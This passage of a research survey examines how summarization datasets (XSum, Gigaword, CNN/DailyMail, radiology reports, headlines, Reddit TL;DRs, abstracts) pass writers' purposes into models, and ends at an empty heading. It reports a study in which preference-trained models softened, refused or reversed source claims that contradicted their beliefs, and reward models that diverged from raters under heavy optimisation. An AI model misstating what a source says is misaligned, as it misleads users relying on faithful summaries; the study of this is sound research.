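Some Gigaword headlines served newsroom purposes unrelated to summarizing. The headline on a report of a rugby match between the United States and Uruguay reads "London testing, please ignore." Another ends with "by Carole Landry", presumably the reporter's byline. Nearly 14 percent of the Gigaword sample was incomplete or irrelevant. Such targets also distort evaluation. One model correctly wrote that the United States had beaten Uruguay 21-16, but its summary shares no words with the rugby report's headline.

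The three rates fit the idea that defects depend on how much of the author's context the dataset builders kept. A headline writer can use the whole story, but a model trained on Gigaword sees only about a sentence of it. XSum provides the article without the one sentence that introduces its facts, and CNN/DailyMail provides the whole article. This is only a plausible reading, because the datasets differ in other ways too. However, Tejaswin and colleagues also trace the differences in quality to how builders collected the data.

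Tejaswin and colleagues' figure for XSum is well below the 76.9 percent that Maynez and colleagues found, probably because the two groups used different methods. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary if the annotators agreed on a single unsupported word, while Tejaswin and colleagues looked for missing entities and ideas. These judgments are also hard to make consistently. The two people who labeled the pairs agreed on only 68 to 73 percent of them before discussing the rest. For the English part of XL-Sum, Gilhuly and Shahzad cite a manual review that found that 37 percent of summaries contained information that couldn't be inferred from the article. The measured share of BBC summaries with additions therefore varies with the annotators and the method, but it is large in every case.

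### Whether added background is a fault

Maynez and colleagues accept unsupported content in a summary if it is true and makes the summary better. They point out that people naturally use background knowledge when they summarize. A news reader, for example, may well be glad to learn which year's election an article is about. Gilhuly and Shahzad, by contrast, consider general knowledge undesirable in a model's summary even if it is correct and relevant, at least when the task is to summarize a given text.

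The disagreement is about the intended task, which can determine whether the same added year is carry-over or useful. A true addition helps someone who wants to understand an event, but it could mislead a lawyer who needs to know what a document states, because nothing in the summary shows which facts came from the document.

Accepting true additions would not have made the models of 2020 reliable. It would have raised BertS2S's share of acceptable summaries from 26.9 to 34.7 percent, leaving nearly two thirds unacceptable. Pretraining did help, since BertS2S's additions were correct more often than those of the other three models, and later models have far more general knowledge. A model with enough of it can correctly add that Obama was president.

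Many of the details in a news story's opening sentence concern a single event. Gilhuly and Shahzad print a BBC summary that gives the cost of a planned Robin Hood attraction in Sherwood Forest as £13 million, but none of the seven systems' summaries include that figure. General knowledge is little help with such a figure, and no help with a patient's private medical history.

### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

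Real radiology reports often compare the current scan with earlier ones, as in the invented example. In one, the heart is slightly enlarged, "unchanged from the prior radiograph". Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, studied the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images. They listed 18 keywords that radiologists use to refer to earlier studies and found at least one in 76.3 percent of the reports. The true share of reports with a comparison is probably lower, because one keyword, "change", also appears in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine".

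Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, used likelihood training on radiology reports to build RadTex, a model that writes a report from an X-ray. In one version, 43.0 percent of the generated reports referred to earlier studies, although the model had been given none. The researchers then deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, which reduced the references by 99.8 percent.

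This tests the cause directly, which the XSum comparison does not. When the researchers changed the training text, the habit nearly disappeared, so the radiologists' reports must have been its source.

The 99.8 percent figure should be treated with some caution, however, because the same search program chose the sentences to delete and counted the references afterward. Quigley and colleagues describe deleting sentences that contained "prior" or "compar", which would miss many comparisons. They print a report in which the final RadTex model, trained on the cleaned text, still describes the outline of the middle of the chest as "stable in appearance".

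Deleting the sentences also caused a 4.0 percent drop in a score for whether the generated reports mention the right conditions. One likely reason is that a sentence comparing two scans often contains a finding as well. In a report that Ramesh and colleagues reproduce, the sentence that mentions pneumonia opens with "Compared to the prior radiograph", so deleting it would remove the diagnosis too. On a separate test of how well the model's image component could identify conditions, the deletion raised the score from 78.7 to 79.3 out of 100.

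Ramesh and colleagues tried to keep the findings by removing only individual words. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop a program that marks each word to keep or remove. The program cut the number of keywords in the whole collection by 68 percent. But it could only delete words, which sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours," and some sentences need rewriting. For example, "Heart size is stable" is informative only to a doctor who knows the earlier size, so the medical annotators who prepared the test reports had to replace it with a description of the heart as it is now.

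They then retrained a system that picks the existing reports or sentences that best match a new X-ray, rather than writing its own. When it outputs "unchanged", it is repeating what a radiologist wrote, probably correctly, about another patient. Training on the edited reports slightly improved all three clinical measures they used. On one measure of similarity in meaning to radiologists' reports, the best score rose from 0.229 to 0.235. The annotators had also removed the comparisons from the test reports, so some of the gain may reflect a closer match in style.

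### Giving the model the earlier scans

Doctors want reports to compare new scans with earlier ones, so removing these comparisons loses useful information. When an earlier scan exists, the model should compare the scans as the radiologist did, but it can't if its input leaves the earlier scan out. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the missing context to the input. Its models received the current images, the reason for the examination, the imaging technique and, where available, up to two earlier studies with their reports.

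To see whether this would stop invented comparisons, they trained one version of the model MedGemma-4B with the context and another without it. They then tested both without any context and searched the output for 33 expressions such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". Such expressions appeared in 22.9 percent of the reports of findings from the version trained without context and 10.7 percent of those from the version trained with it. For impressions, the part of a report that gives the conclusions, the shares were 43.8 and 25.8 percent.

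The mixture formula predicts this improvement, which came with little loss of accuracy. With no context at test time, the two versions scored within about a point of each other on the main test set for whether their reports contained the right findings.

A quarter of the impressions still contained these expressions. Some may be false alarms, since "recent" and "developing" do not always refer to an earlier scan. The context in the dataset is also incomplete. Kang and colleagues show a report that describes air around the lung as "new from prior exam", although the dataset supplies no earlier exam for that patient. Pairs like this still teach a model to make comparisons with exams it has not been given.

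When the models had context in both training and testing, their reports became more accurate. The largest, Lingshu-7B, gained the most, with its score for impressions on the main test set rising from 49.3 to 57.0. It had done worse than both smaller models without context, but matched or slightly beat the better of them once context was added. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason, but the result is consistent with the point that a larger model cannot make up for information missing from its source.

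### Faithfulness in current models

Developers now usually get news summaries by giving a general model instructions, without training it on the openings of BBC articles. Gilhuly and Shahzad think this makes defective training targets less of a worry, although the quality of text in pretraining and instruction training still matters. Report generators such as those Kang and colleagues tested still train on what radiologists wrote, and in 2025 they still clearly referred to context that was not in their input.

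The work on XSum is now used mainly as a test. *Thomson* (2026), for example, includes 1,250 items based on the annotations by Maynez and colleagues, in which a model must judge whether a summary is faithful to its article. For summaries that models write themselves, the company Vectara has run a widely cited leaderboard since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes how the leaderboard uses automatic detection to estimate how often summaries contain unsupported content or contradict the source.

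Vectara later introduced a harder set of documents to challenge the strongest models. The blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (Intelligibberish, 2026) gives March 2026 rates on this set of 10.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken both. These rates are not comparable with the 73 to 79 percent for the models trained on XSum, because the documents and the way of judging differ, but they suggest that a model can summarize without routinely adding to the source.

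Current models also summarize documents less faithfully when the documents contradict what the models believe. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models and training stages on 940 pairs of documents they had written. The documents in each pair were identical except for a central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one document and contradicted it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99 percent of the documents that matched its beliefs and 66.7 percent of the others, a gap of 32.3 points. Every model showed a gap, the smallest being 3.8 points.

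Here the models refuse, soften or even reverse what the source states, whereas the XSum models added to it. The cause also differs. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example responses and 31.2 points after training on preference labels. Zahraei and colleagues propose that the labels penalized faithful summaries of false or harmful claims. If so, the summaries reflect the purpose of the developers, who did not want their models to spread such claims, rather than that of the original writers. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs for a smaller model so that faithful summaries were preferred, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

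## Headlines and news highlights written to win readers

Readers see a headline while they are still deciding what to read, but they reach the BBC's opening sentence after they have opened the article. A publisher funded by advertising needs readers to pick its story, so its headline writers have a reason to attract them that someone who only wants to summarize the article doesn't have.

### What editors want from a headline

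Many news sites run *A/B tests* on headlines, showing different visitors different headlines for the same story and comparing how often they click. Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, interviewed nine people who worked on headlines at publishers and one person at a company that sold testing tools. The goal of every testing program they heard about was more traffic.

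Most interviewees saw little conflict between traffic and quality. Their rules for a good headline included naming important people, giving numbers and using terms people search for, all of which would suit a summary too. Eight of the ten disliked headlines that withhold key information to make people click, and described them as a thing of the past. Yet the New York Post had tested the headline "You'll never guess how much porn Americans watch", and one interviewee knew reporters who deliberately wrote clickbait to win the tests. Editors could veto headlines for inaccuracy, but those grounds don't cover an accurate headline that withholds information.

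*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) points out that editors also have to compress a story to fit the headline, and that people often read only the headline. Compression can remove a story's qualifications, but a summarizer has to compress too. Of the four aims (clicks, search ranking, brevity and information), only clicks give an editor a reason to hide or exaggerate the main fact.

Estimates of how often editors write headlines to win readers vary widely. In *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) found clickbait in nearly half of the Croatian headlines they analyzed from 20 years of mainstream and fringe outlets. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 63,926 Chinese headlines from January to September 2026. Headlines built on suspense, threat or several kinds of manipulation at once made up 6.8 percent of those from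 the news agency Xinhua and 17.2 percent of those from the regional site Jingchu Net. The two studies defined their categories differently, so their totals are not comparable. But the spread among outlets in the Chinese audit suggests that a model's exposure to sensational headlines depends a good deal on which outlets are in its training data.

### Descriptions for search engines and social media

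The code of a web page also includes short descriptions that search engines and social media sites can display beside a link. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million articles from 38 publishers in *Newsroom* and used these descriptions as the target summaries. Where a page had several, they preferred the one meant for social media.

Grusky and colleagues say that newsrooms wrote the descriptions explicitly to summarize. That is probably true of many, but a description that appears beside a link also advertises the article. Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO*, published in April 2026, long after the dataset, is an example. Its main news is that Google had experimented with using language models to rewrite publishers' headlines in search results. The description says only that Google is trying to "repackage news" and adds a quotation about Google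 as a competitor, so readers have to click to learn what Google did.

The Newsroom paper measures how much the descriptions copy from their articles and finds large differences between publishers. It does not measure how many descriptions tease the reader, so there is better evidence for the dataset's size and variety than for its fit to the task.

### Which headlines readers click

The best public evidence of which headlines get clicks comes from Upworthy, an American site that tested headlines for every article it published. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts an early success, in which the founders renamed a video from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby ...". It drew 17 million views. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 of the site's experiments from 2013 to 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

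Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, covering about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so differences between stories could not explain why one headline did better. The researchers used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words, and adjusted for length, reading difficulty and date. They committed to their predictions before receiving the main data.

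In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline to about 1.42 percent. The predictions for particular emotions were less well supported. Sad words raised clicks as expected, but fearful words lowered them, and the result for angry words was inconclusive.

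However, Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than single words, so a headline containing "awful" may differ from its rivals in other ways that the adjustments miss. Matias (2024) reported that 22 percent of the tests in the archive might not have assigned headlines to visitors at random, probably because a server stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone for a while. When Robertson and colleagues left those tests out, their results hardly changed. Matias also summarizes a second study, of 24,333 headline pairs, in which negative emotion words and greater length both raised clicks.

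An incentive of this size does not necessarily change the text much. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, even though readers clicked less on headlines with positive words. The site presented itself as a source of positive news, and its writers apparently kept to that.

### What headline generators learned

Early headline generators trained mostly on pairs of first sentences and headlines from Gigaword. In *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) looked at the output of UniLM, which had the best ROUGE scores on this dataset at the time. For a report on blood clots, it produced a headline ending in "the detroit news". For a report on a soccer player's new contract, it wrote "english football league tables".

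These look like newsroom labels. Editors use a credit to see where a story came from and a standing title to find the league tables, but neither belongs in a summary of the story. They are small, clear cases of carry-over, although nobody traced them to particular training headlines.

UniLM also gave November as the date of a report from August 2009, the kind of mistake that hidden context produces. To see how often headlines went beyond their sources, Matsumaru and colleagues had three people judge 1,000 English and 1,000 Japanese pairs of headlines and articles. The first sentence supported 70.3 percent of the English headlines, and the full article supported 92.8 percent. The first three sentences supported 61.4 percent of the Japanese headlines, and the full article supported 94.2 percent.

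This comparison helps to separate exaggeration from missing facts. If a headline mentions something from the fifth paragraph, giving the model the whole article solves the problem, but the whole article won't support a headline that inflates the story. About three quarters of the unsupported English headlines were of the first kind. The rest made up 7.2 percent of all the English headlines, so false exaggeration can account for at most that share, and some of those headlines presumably failed for other reasons.

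However, the judges were checking facts, so they would have passed a headline that teased or alarmed readers without stating anything false. Gigaword is also a poor place to look for clickbait because its creators removed every headline containing a question mark, and questions are one of the most common ways to tease readers.

Matsumaru and colleagues then trained a classifier to find headlines that the source did not support. They used it to remove 29 percent of the English training pairs, and replaced the removed headlines with ones that a model had written for the same sources. In a sample of 109 generated headlines, the share that a human judge considered truthful rose from 77 to 85 percent. The ROUGE score barely changed, from 35.80 to 35.85. In one case, the original model placed a killing in Kashmir that had happened in southern Egypt, while the retrained model gave no location.

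This evidence is modest because it rests on one judge and a difference of nine headlines, but it is consistent with the experiments on edited radiology reports.

### Training for attractiveness

The generators did not learn everything that headline writers were trying to do. In *Hooks in the Headline*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a standard model on about 146,000 headlines from the New York Times and CNN, each paired with a short abstract of the article. Three raters then used a 1-to-10 scale to score headlines for 50 abstracts. The table also includes a version trained to write clickbait.

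| Headlines | Relevance | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Written by journalists | 5.89 | 8.93 |
| Standard model | 6.21 | 8.47 |
| Clickbait model | 5.83 | 9.29 |

The standard model's headlines were more relevant than the journalists' but less attractive. For an article on the anniversary of the Berlin Wall, the journalist wrote "The wall Berlin can't quite demolish", and the model wrote "Construction of Berlin wall is commemorated".

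The model's headlines were less attractive than the journalists', which suggests that the journalists' wish to attract readers doesn't carry over automatically. One likely reason is that every good hook is different. It is easy to predict from the abstract that "Berlin" and "wall" will appear in the headline, but hard to predict a joke about demolition, so a system that favors likely words tends to drop the joke. Jin and colleagues offer the related explanation that the model can't learn a distinct style because the training headlines mix many.

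Their clickbait model was trained on more uniform text. It learned to write headlines from abstracts while also learning to restore 500,000 clickbait headlines in which a program had deleted some words and shuffled others. The researchers reserved some of the model's parameters for the style, so that it could apply the style to new articles without having seen a clickbait headline paired with its article. Raters found the results more attractive than the journalists' headlines. With 50 abstracts and three raters, the exact ranking may not be reliable, but the gap of 0.82 between the two models is larger.

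The designers wanted attractiveness, so this isn't carry-over. It does show that a model can learn the features of clickbait when its training concentrates them. Training mainly on one sensational outlet might produce a similar concentration by accident.

### The highlights beside CNN and Daily Mail articles

CNN and the Daily Mail put a few bullet-point highlights next to many of their online articles. Readers see them with the headline and the story, so a highlight does not have to introduce its subject or follow from the one before. The CNN/DailyMail dataset joins these highlights into a paragraph and treats it as a summary.

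*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) uses an article about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000 to explain why the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail read so badly as paragraphs. The article's highlights begin with a "rare tote" and end with two celebrities who like Hermès. They omit the price, and the brand name appears only in the last sentence.

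Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights. They checked this surprising result themselves and generally agreed with the raters. This was partly why they used Reddit posts instead. In Newsroom's human evaluation, the first three sentences also scored higher than any system tested.

The highlights and the opening sentences come from the same newsrooms, so skill probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Reporters usually put the main facts first, in connected prose, for readers who may not finish the story, a purpose close to summarizing. The highlights, by contrast, appear beside a story the reader already has open.

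Zhang and colleagues compared the newsroom references with summaries by several models, using 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. One model, Pegasus, had been trained on the references. Another, Instruct Davinci, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It wrote summaries either from an instruction alone or with five references as examples. Paid raters judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

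| Summaries | Dataset | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom references | CNN/DailyMail | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Pegasus | CNN/DailyMail | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | CNN/DailyMail | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | CNN/DailyMail | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 |
| Newsroom references | XSum | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | XSum | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
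| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | XSum | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | XSum | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |

On XSum, adding five BBC sentences to the prompt as examples lowered the share of faithful summaries from 97 to 77 percent. The model was the same in both conditions, so the examples must have caused the drop. A model that can summarize faithfully may still add unsupported details when the examples in its prompt contain them.

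The highlights had no such effect. Giving Instruct Davinci five of them as examples made little difference, and Pegasus wrote more coherent summaries than the highlights it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that another model trained on this dataset copied extensively from the articles. If Pegasus did the same, that may explain its coherent summaries, because long passages copied from a connected story keep much of the story's coherence.

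Zhang and colleagues also paid six freelance writers $4 per article to write new summaries of about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter that keeps readers up to date. In a quality check covering both datasets, raters judged 93 percent of these summaries faithful, compared with 64 percent of the newsroom references, and scored their coherence at 4.39, compared with 3.59. The comparison is a little unfair to the BBC, because the freelancers saw the opening sentence that XSum removes. Other raters compared the freelancers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's and liked the two equally well overall.

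Better references also made ROUGE more useful for judging faithfulness. Models with higher ROUGE scores tended to be slightly less faithful when the references were the BBC sentences, but more faithful when the references were the freelancers' summaries.

Instruction training made a large difference, which is relevant to whether later training can remove habits learned from text written for other purposes. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, followed its summary of the handbag article with the question "What is the main idea of the article?", probably because it had seen many reading exercises. It also called the bag the most expensive in the world, which the article contradicts. The instruction-trained Instruct Davinci did neither. On CNN/DailyMail, even an instruction-trained model with about 350 million parameters scored 4.02 for coherence, against 2.65 for the original GPT-3.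 Zhang and colleagues could not tell which part of the instruction training was responsible because OpenAI had not published the details.

### Headlines from current models

Recent tests give mixed evidence on whether models write sensational headlines. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that two professional journalists examined a small sample of headlines that models had written for Italian news articles. The models often did not follow length limits, and they tended to use definitive wording that left less open than the editorial teams' headlines did, which is nearly the opposite of withholding information. Yet in the one example printed, the news agency's headline said only that researchers had recorded the whisper of young humpback whales, while the model's much longer headline called the whisper "a secret to survive" (in translation).

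Current models can write clickbait on request. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes using a model to turn neutral headlines into clickbait. These examples train a detector, which then steers another model away from clickbait as it writes. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) compares negative headlines that models wrote on request with real ones. Neither study measures how models write headlines when they aren't asked to make them dramatic.

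Google has shown model-written headlines to the public. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its personalized news feed, Discover, showed a PCMag article under the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", although the article reported the opposite. In a separate search experiment, Google replaced a headline from The Verge about Microsoft "rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". The replacement keeps the mocking tone but doesn't mention Microsoft or the rebranding. Google said the search experiment aimed to match titles more closely to people's queries, so the odd wording may come more from that aim than from anything the model learned from editors.

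These cases show at most that models' headlines resemble newsroom headlines. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) studies how models respond to headlines labeled false. It suggests that its results may reflect patterns in the training text, but notes that testing this would require access to that text or to the models' internals. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without sensational headlines and then ask both versions for plain ones.

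## TL;DRs and abstracts in which authors summarize their own work

Reddit users who add a TL;DR to a post and scientists who write an abstract are summarizing their own text, unlike reporters and headline writers, who mostly summarize other people's affairs. These writers know better than anyone what their text means, so their summaries are attractive training targets. They also usually want something from the reader, such as advice on a relationship or a favorable peer review.

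### Reddit posts and their TL;DRs

Völske and colleagues built the Reddit dataset in 2017 by searching posts for the letters "TL;DR". According to *Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization* (2022), the original program allowed up to three characters between "tl" and "dr", so it also matched phrases like "abruptly dropped". When an author put the TL;DR near the top, the program could label almost the whole post as the summary. Both errors came from the program, so they aren't evidence of what the people writing the posts wanted.

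Stiennon and colleagues cleaned the roughly 3 million posts in two steps. They first removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, all comments, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts on topics such as suicide. They also dropped posts with titles starting with "Edit" or "Update", because these usually follow up on an earlier post and make little sense without it. This left 287,790 posts. They then removed posts whose TL;DRs began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", were too profane, or fell outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens, leaving 123,169. The length limits made it easier to compare the TL;DRs fairly with model-written summaries, which tended to be long. They also excluded TL;DRs under 16 tokens, which were usually poor.

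The filters removed some traces of forum conversation but kept the requests for help. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships, and the forum r/relationships alone supplied 54 percent. Many of the others come from forums where people ask about money, the law, jobs or dogs. A TL;DR on such a forum has to get readers to answer, so it often ends with the question.

On r/tifu, which supplied 6.6 percent of the filtered posts, people tell stories about their own embarrassing mistakes. *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018) notes that the forum's rules require every post to end with a TL;DR describing the mistake and its consequences, and that posts breaking the rules get removed. Authors there write a TL;DR partly to keep their post up, but a TL;DR that follows the rule is close to an ordinary summary.

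### Is a request for advice part of the summary?

In the beach-date post, a 20-year-old man who has never been on a date plans to cycle to the beach with a woman he met at a festival. His own TL;DR ends "What to bring with me, what to do?" A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained only to imitate TL;DRs, ended its summary with almost the same two questions. The version trained further on human feedback replaced the questions with a statement that he would like some tips, and ended with "Thanks!"

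The request for tips looks like a clear sign of the author's purpose, which Stiennon and colleagues had made part of the task. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Under "purpose", raters had to consider whether the summary served the same purpose as the post. The guide for scoring coverage gave asking for advice as an example of a purpose that a summary should match. For news articles, the researchers told raters to give less weight to matching the writer's intent.

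By the definition used here, the man's request for advice is not carry-over in this system, because it serves the intended task. The same words would be carry-over in a tool that summarizes posts for a sociologist who studies dating, because the sociologist needs to know that the man asked for advice but does not need to be asked for it.

To some extent, this lets designers excuse any mark by writing it into the instructions, but their instructions can also conflict. Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries overall by how faithfully they convey the post to someone who reads only the summary. "He wants to know what to bring" would meet that standard as well as the question does, and "Thanks!" doesn't help meet it. The thanks can be defended only as a match for the post's style, the last item on the list. The designers also wrote these instructions for a dataset they had already chosen, so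 the found text may have influenced their idea of the task.

Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of TL;DRs that r/tifu posters had written for their own posts, then had their reward models score both versions. The question has little point there, because people post to r/tifu to tell a story. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the original higher only 34.3 percent of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 74.5 percent of the time.

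Both reward models tended to favor longer summaries, but length probably does not explain the smaller model's choice. When it compared a post's title with the same title written twice, it chose the single title 84.6 percent of the time. The dataset was full of advice posts, so the model more likely learned that good summaries end by asking for help. It could have learned this from the TL;DRs it first trained on or from raters who favored such requests where they were appropriate, but the test does not show which.

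The larger model's better result supports the objection that models can use context to tell purposes apart. The summarizers' input began with the name of the forum. If the reward models' input did too, both reward models had the information they needed, and the larger one made better use of it. The larger model still preferred the added question about a quarter of the time. The test covers only the reward models, so it does not show how often the summarizers would add such a question to a summary of an r/tifu story.

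### Human feedback against the authors' TL;DRs

In their main experiment, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare model-written summaries with the TL;DRs that people had written for their own posts. A model that imitated these people perfectly would win half of the comparisons. A 13-billion-parameter model with likelihood training alone won 43 percent, while a model a tenth of its size that had also trained on human feedback won 61 percent. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model wrote longer summaries, which raised its win rate by about 5 points, but it still won about 65 percent after the researchers adjusted for length.

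Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall score to 45 percent of the larger feedback model's summaries, 23 percent of the authors' TL;DRs, and 20 percent of those by a same-sized model trained without feedback. The feedback model did better on every quality they scored, especially coverage. One would expect TL;DRs to be weak on coverage, since their writers can rely on the full post being on the same page.

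Likelihood training brought the models close to the quality of the authors' own TL;DRs, and later training on scores based on the designers' criteria took them past it. The authors' TL;DRs therefore did not limit how well the models could summarize, and later training can correct some of what a model learns from found text.

But the experiment does not show that it corrected for the authors' purposes. Raters had instructions to reward summaries that served the post's purpose, so the gains probably came mostly from other improvements, such as fuller coverage. A win over a TL;DR also does not show what was wrong with it. The author may have hurried, written badly, or left out something obvious to anyone who had read the post.

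When the researchers pushed models harder toward high scores from an earlier reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores and the raters' preferences moved in opposite directions, so more training of the same kind would not have fixed the remaining problems.

When tested on news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on TL;DRs alone scored 4.41 out of 7 for overall summary quality. A model of the same size with only general pretraining scored 4.6 when its prompt included a few example summaries. The feedback model, which had not trained on news summaries either, scored 5.25. These scores suggest that feedback on Reddit posts improved news summaries considerably, while training on TL;DRs alone did not improve them. Length explains part of the difference, because the model trained on TL;DRs alone wrote the shortest summaries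 of the three.

### Paying people to summarize the same posts

The experiment also doesn't show whether feedback was necessary, since likelihood training on better summaries might have worked as well. Stiennon and colleagues could not check this, because collecting the feedback had taken thousands of hours of raters' time and they could not afford to pay for a similar amount of summary writing.

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to write an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens for each of about 6,400 posts from the same dataset. Human judges preferred these summaries to the posters' own TL;DRs 72 percent of the time, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

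The feedback model's success looks less impressive beside this figure. Before the adjustment for length, it beat the Reddit authors about 70 percent of the time, and the paid annotators beat them about as often. The two studies used different judges, so comparing their percentages can't show whether the model or the annotators wrote better summaries. But Scheurer and colleagues also compared their systems directly with the commissioned summaries. Their best system was trained on summaries that a model had revised in response to written criticism, and it used a reward model to pick the best of 64 outputs. Judges preferred its summaries 50.8 percent of the time, effectively a tie. Whether a model writes better summaries than people therefore depends a lot on which people it is compared with.

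The paid annotators had advantages besides a different purpose. They were experienced, they had time, and before writing they had compared two model-written summaries of the same post and criticized a third. The 72 percent figure therefore measures the combined effect of skill, effort and purpose. It also compares only the summaries, so it doesn't show how purpose affects a model trained on them. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same model on each set and look for particular marks, such as summaries that end with a question when the poster didn't ask for anything.

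### Authors and reviewers on the same papers

Scientific papers allow a closer comparison because people with different stakes describe the same work. Researchers who submit a paper through the site OpenReview can add a one-sentence TL;DR for reviewers and other readers. Reviewers often begin their comments by summarizing the paper. *TLDR* (Cachola, Lo and colleagues, 2020) used both sources to build SciTLDR, a dataset of 5,411 summaries of 3,229 computer science papers. Computer science students turned the first 128 words of reviews into summaries of 15 to 25 words, keeping the reviewer's wording where possible.

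Two researchers then recorded what kinds of information the summaries of 76 papers contained. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind.

| Information | Written by authors | Based on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Field or topic | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| Problem or motivation | 29.0 | 32.9 |
| Type of contribution, such as a method or dataset | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| Details of the work | 43.4 | 57.9 |
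| Results | 29.0 | 17.1 |
| Value or significance | 23.7 | 7.9 |

Authors were three times as likely as students to mention the value of the work, with phrases like "novel" or "state-of-the-art", as one would expect from people who want their papers accepted. But the numbers are small, about 18 papers against 6. Cachola and colleagues also told the students to leave out criticism, which may have widened the gap if some left out praise too. Authors mentioned results more often as well, which most readers would welcome, so their wish to impress reviewers did the summaries some good as well as harm.

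The models trained only on the authors' versions. In the printed examples, the models' summaries begin "We propose" and "We study", as an author's would, while a summary based on a review begins "Proposes". The models didn't write the papers they summarize, so the "we" looks like a small carry-over from their training text.

However, the models could have copied the word from the papers. When they were given a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, only 1 to 5 percent of the words in their summaries came from outside that text. This ambiguity affects every dataset of self-written summaries, because the same person wrote the source and the target with the same aims. If a model calls a method novel, it may have learned to praise papers, or it may be accurately repeating the paper's own description. XSum is easier to interpret, because if a model adds a first name that isn't in the article,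 it cannot have copied the name from there.

Cachola and colleagues compared how many kinds of information the summaries contained, but this comparison does not show whether the models praised papers as often as the authors did. To check accuracy, they asked authors to grade summaries of their own papers, and the average grade was 2.5 out of 3. However, an author has little reason to mark down a flattering summary.

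### What abstracts leave out

Abstracts supply far more training pairs than one-sentence TL;DRs. A widely used dataset pairs about 215,000 papers from the arXiv repository with their abstracts. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators read 743 of these abstracts from six fields and found errors in more than 60 percent. In more than 15 percent, errors affected at least half of the text and made it unreadable.

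When Koh and colleagues checked the original papers, they found that many of the errors, such as missing content and sentences broken in the middle, had probably arisen when the dataset's builders converted the files automatically. These figures are therefore not evidence about authors' purposes, and a defect rate means little until someone has traced the causes. A model trained on the broken sentences might still learn to produce them, though no author intended them.

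The audit did find one feature of the abstracts that likely reflects their purpose. Annotators noted which part of the paper each sentence of an abstract described, and outside quantitative biology, the abstracts did not discuss the limitations of the research. Koh and colleagues connect this to the common practice of writing abstracts to attract readers, and point out that most researchers would find the limitations informative.

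Abstracts omit limitations so regularly that a model can easily learn to do the same. This would be hard to notice, since a summary can leave out every limitation of a study without stating anything unsupported. Faithfulness checks like those used on XSum would not detect it. Koh and colleagues did not test whether models trained on abstracts leave out limitations, so this is still only a prediction, though a plausible one.

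### Spin in reports of medical trials

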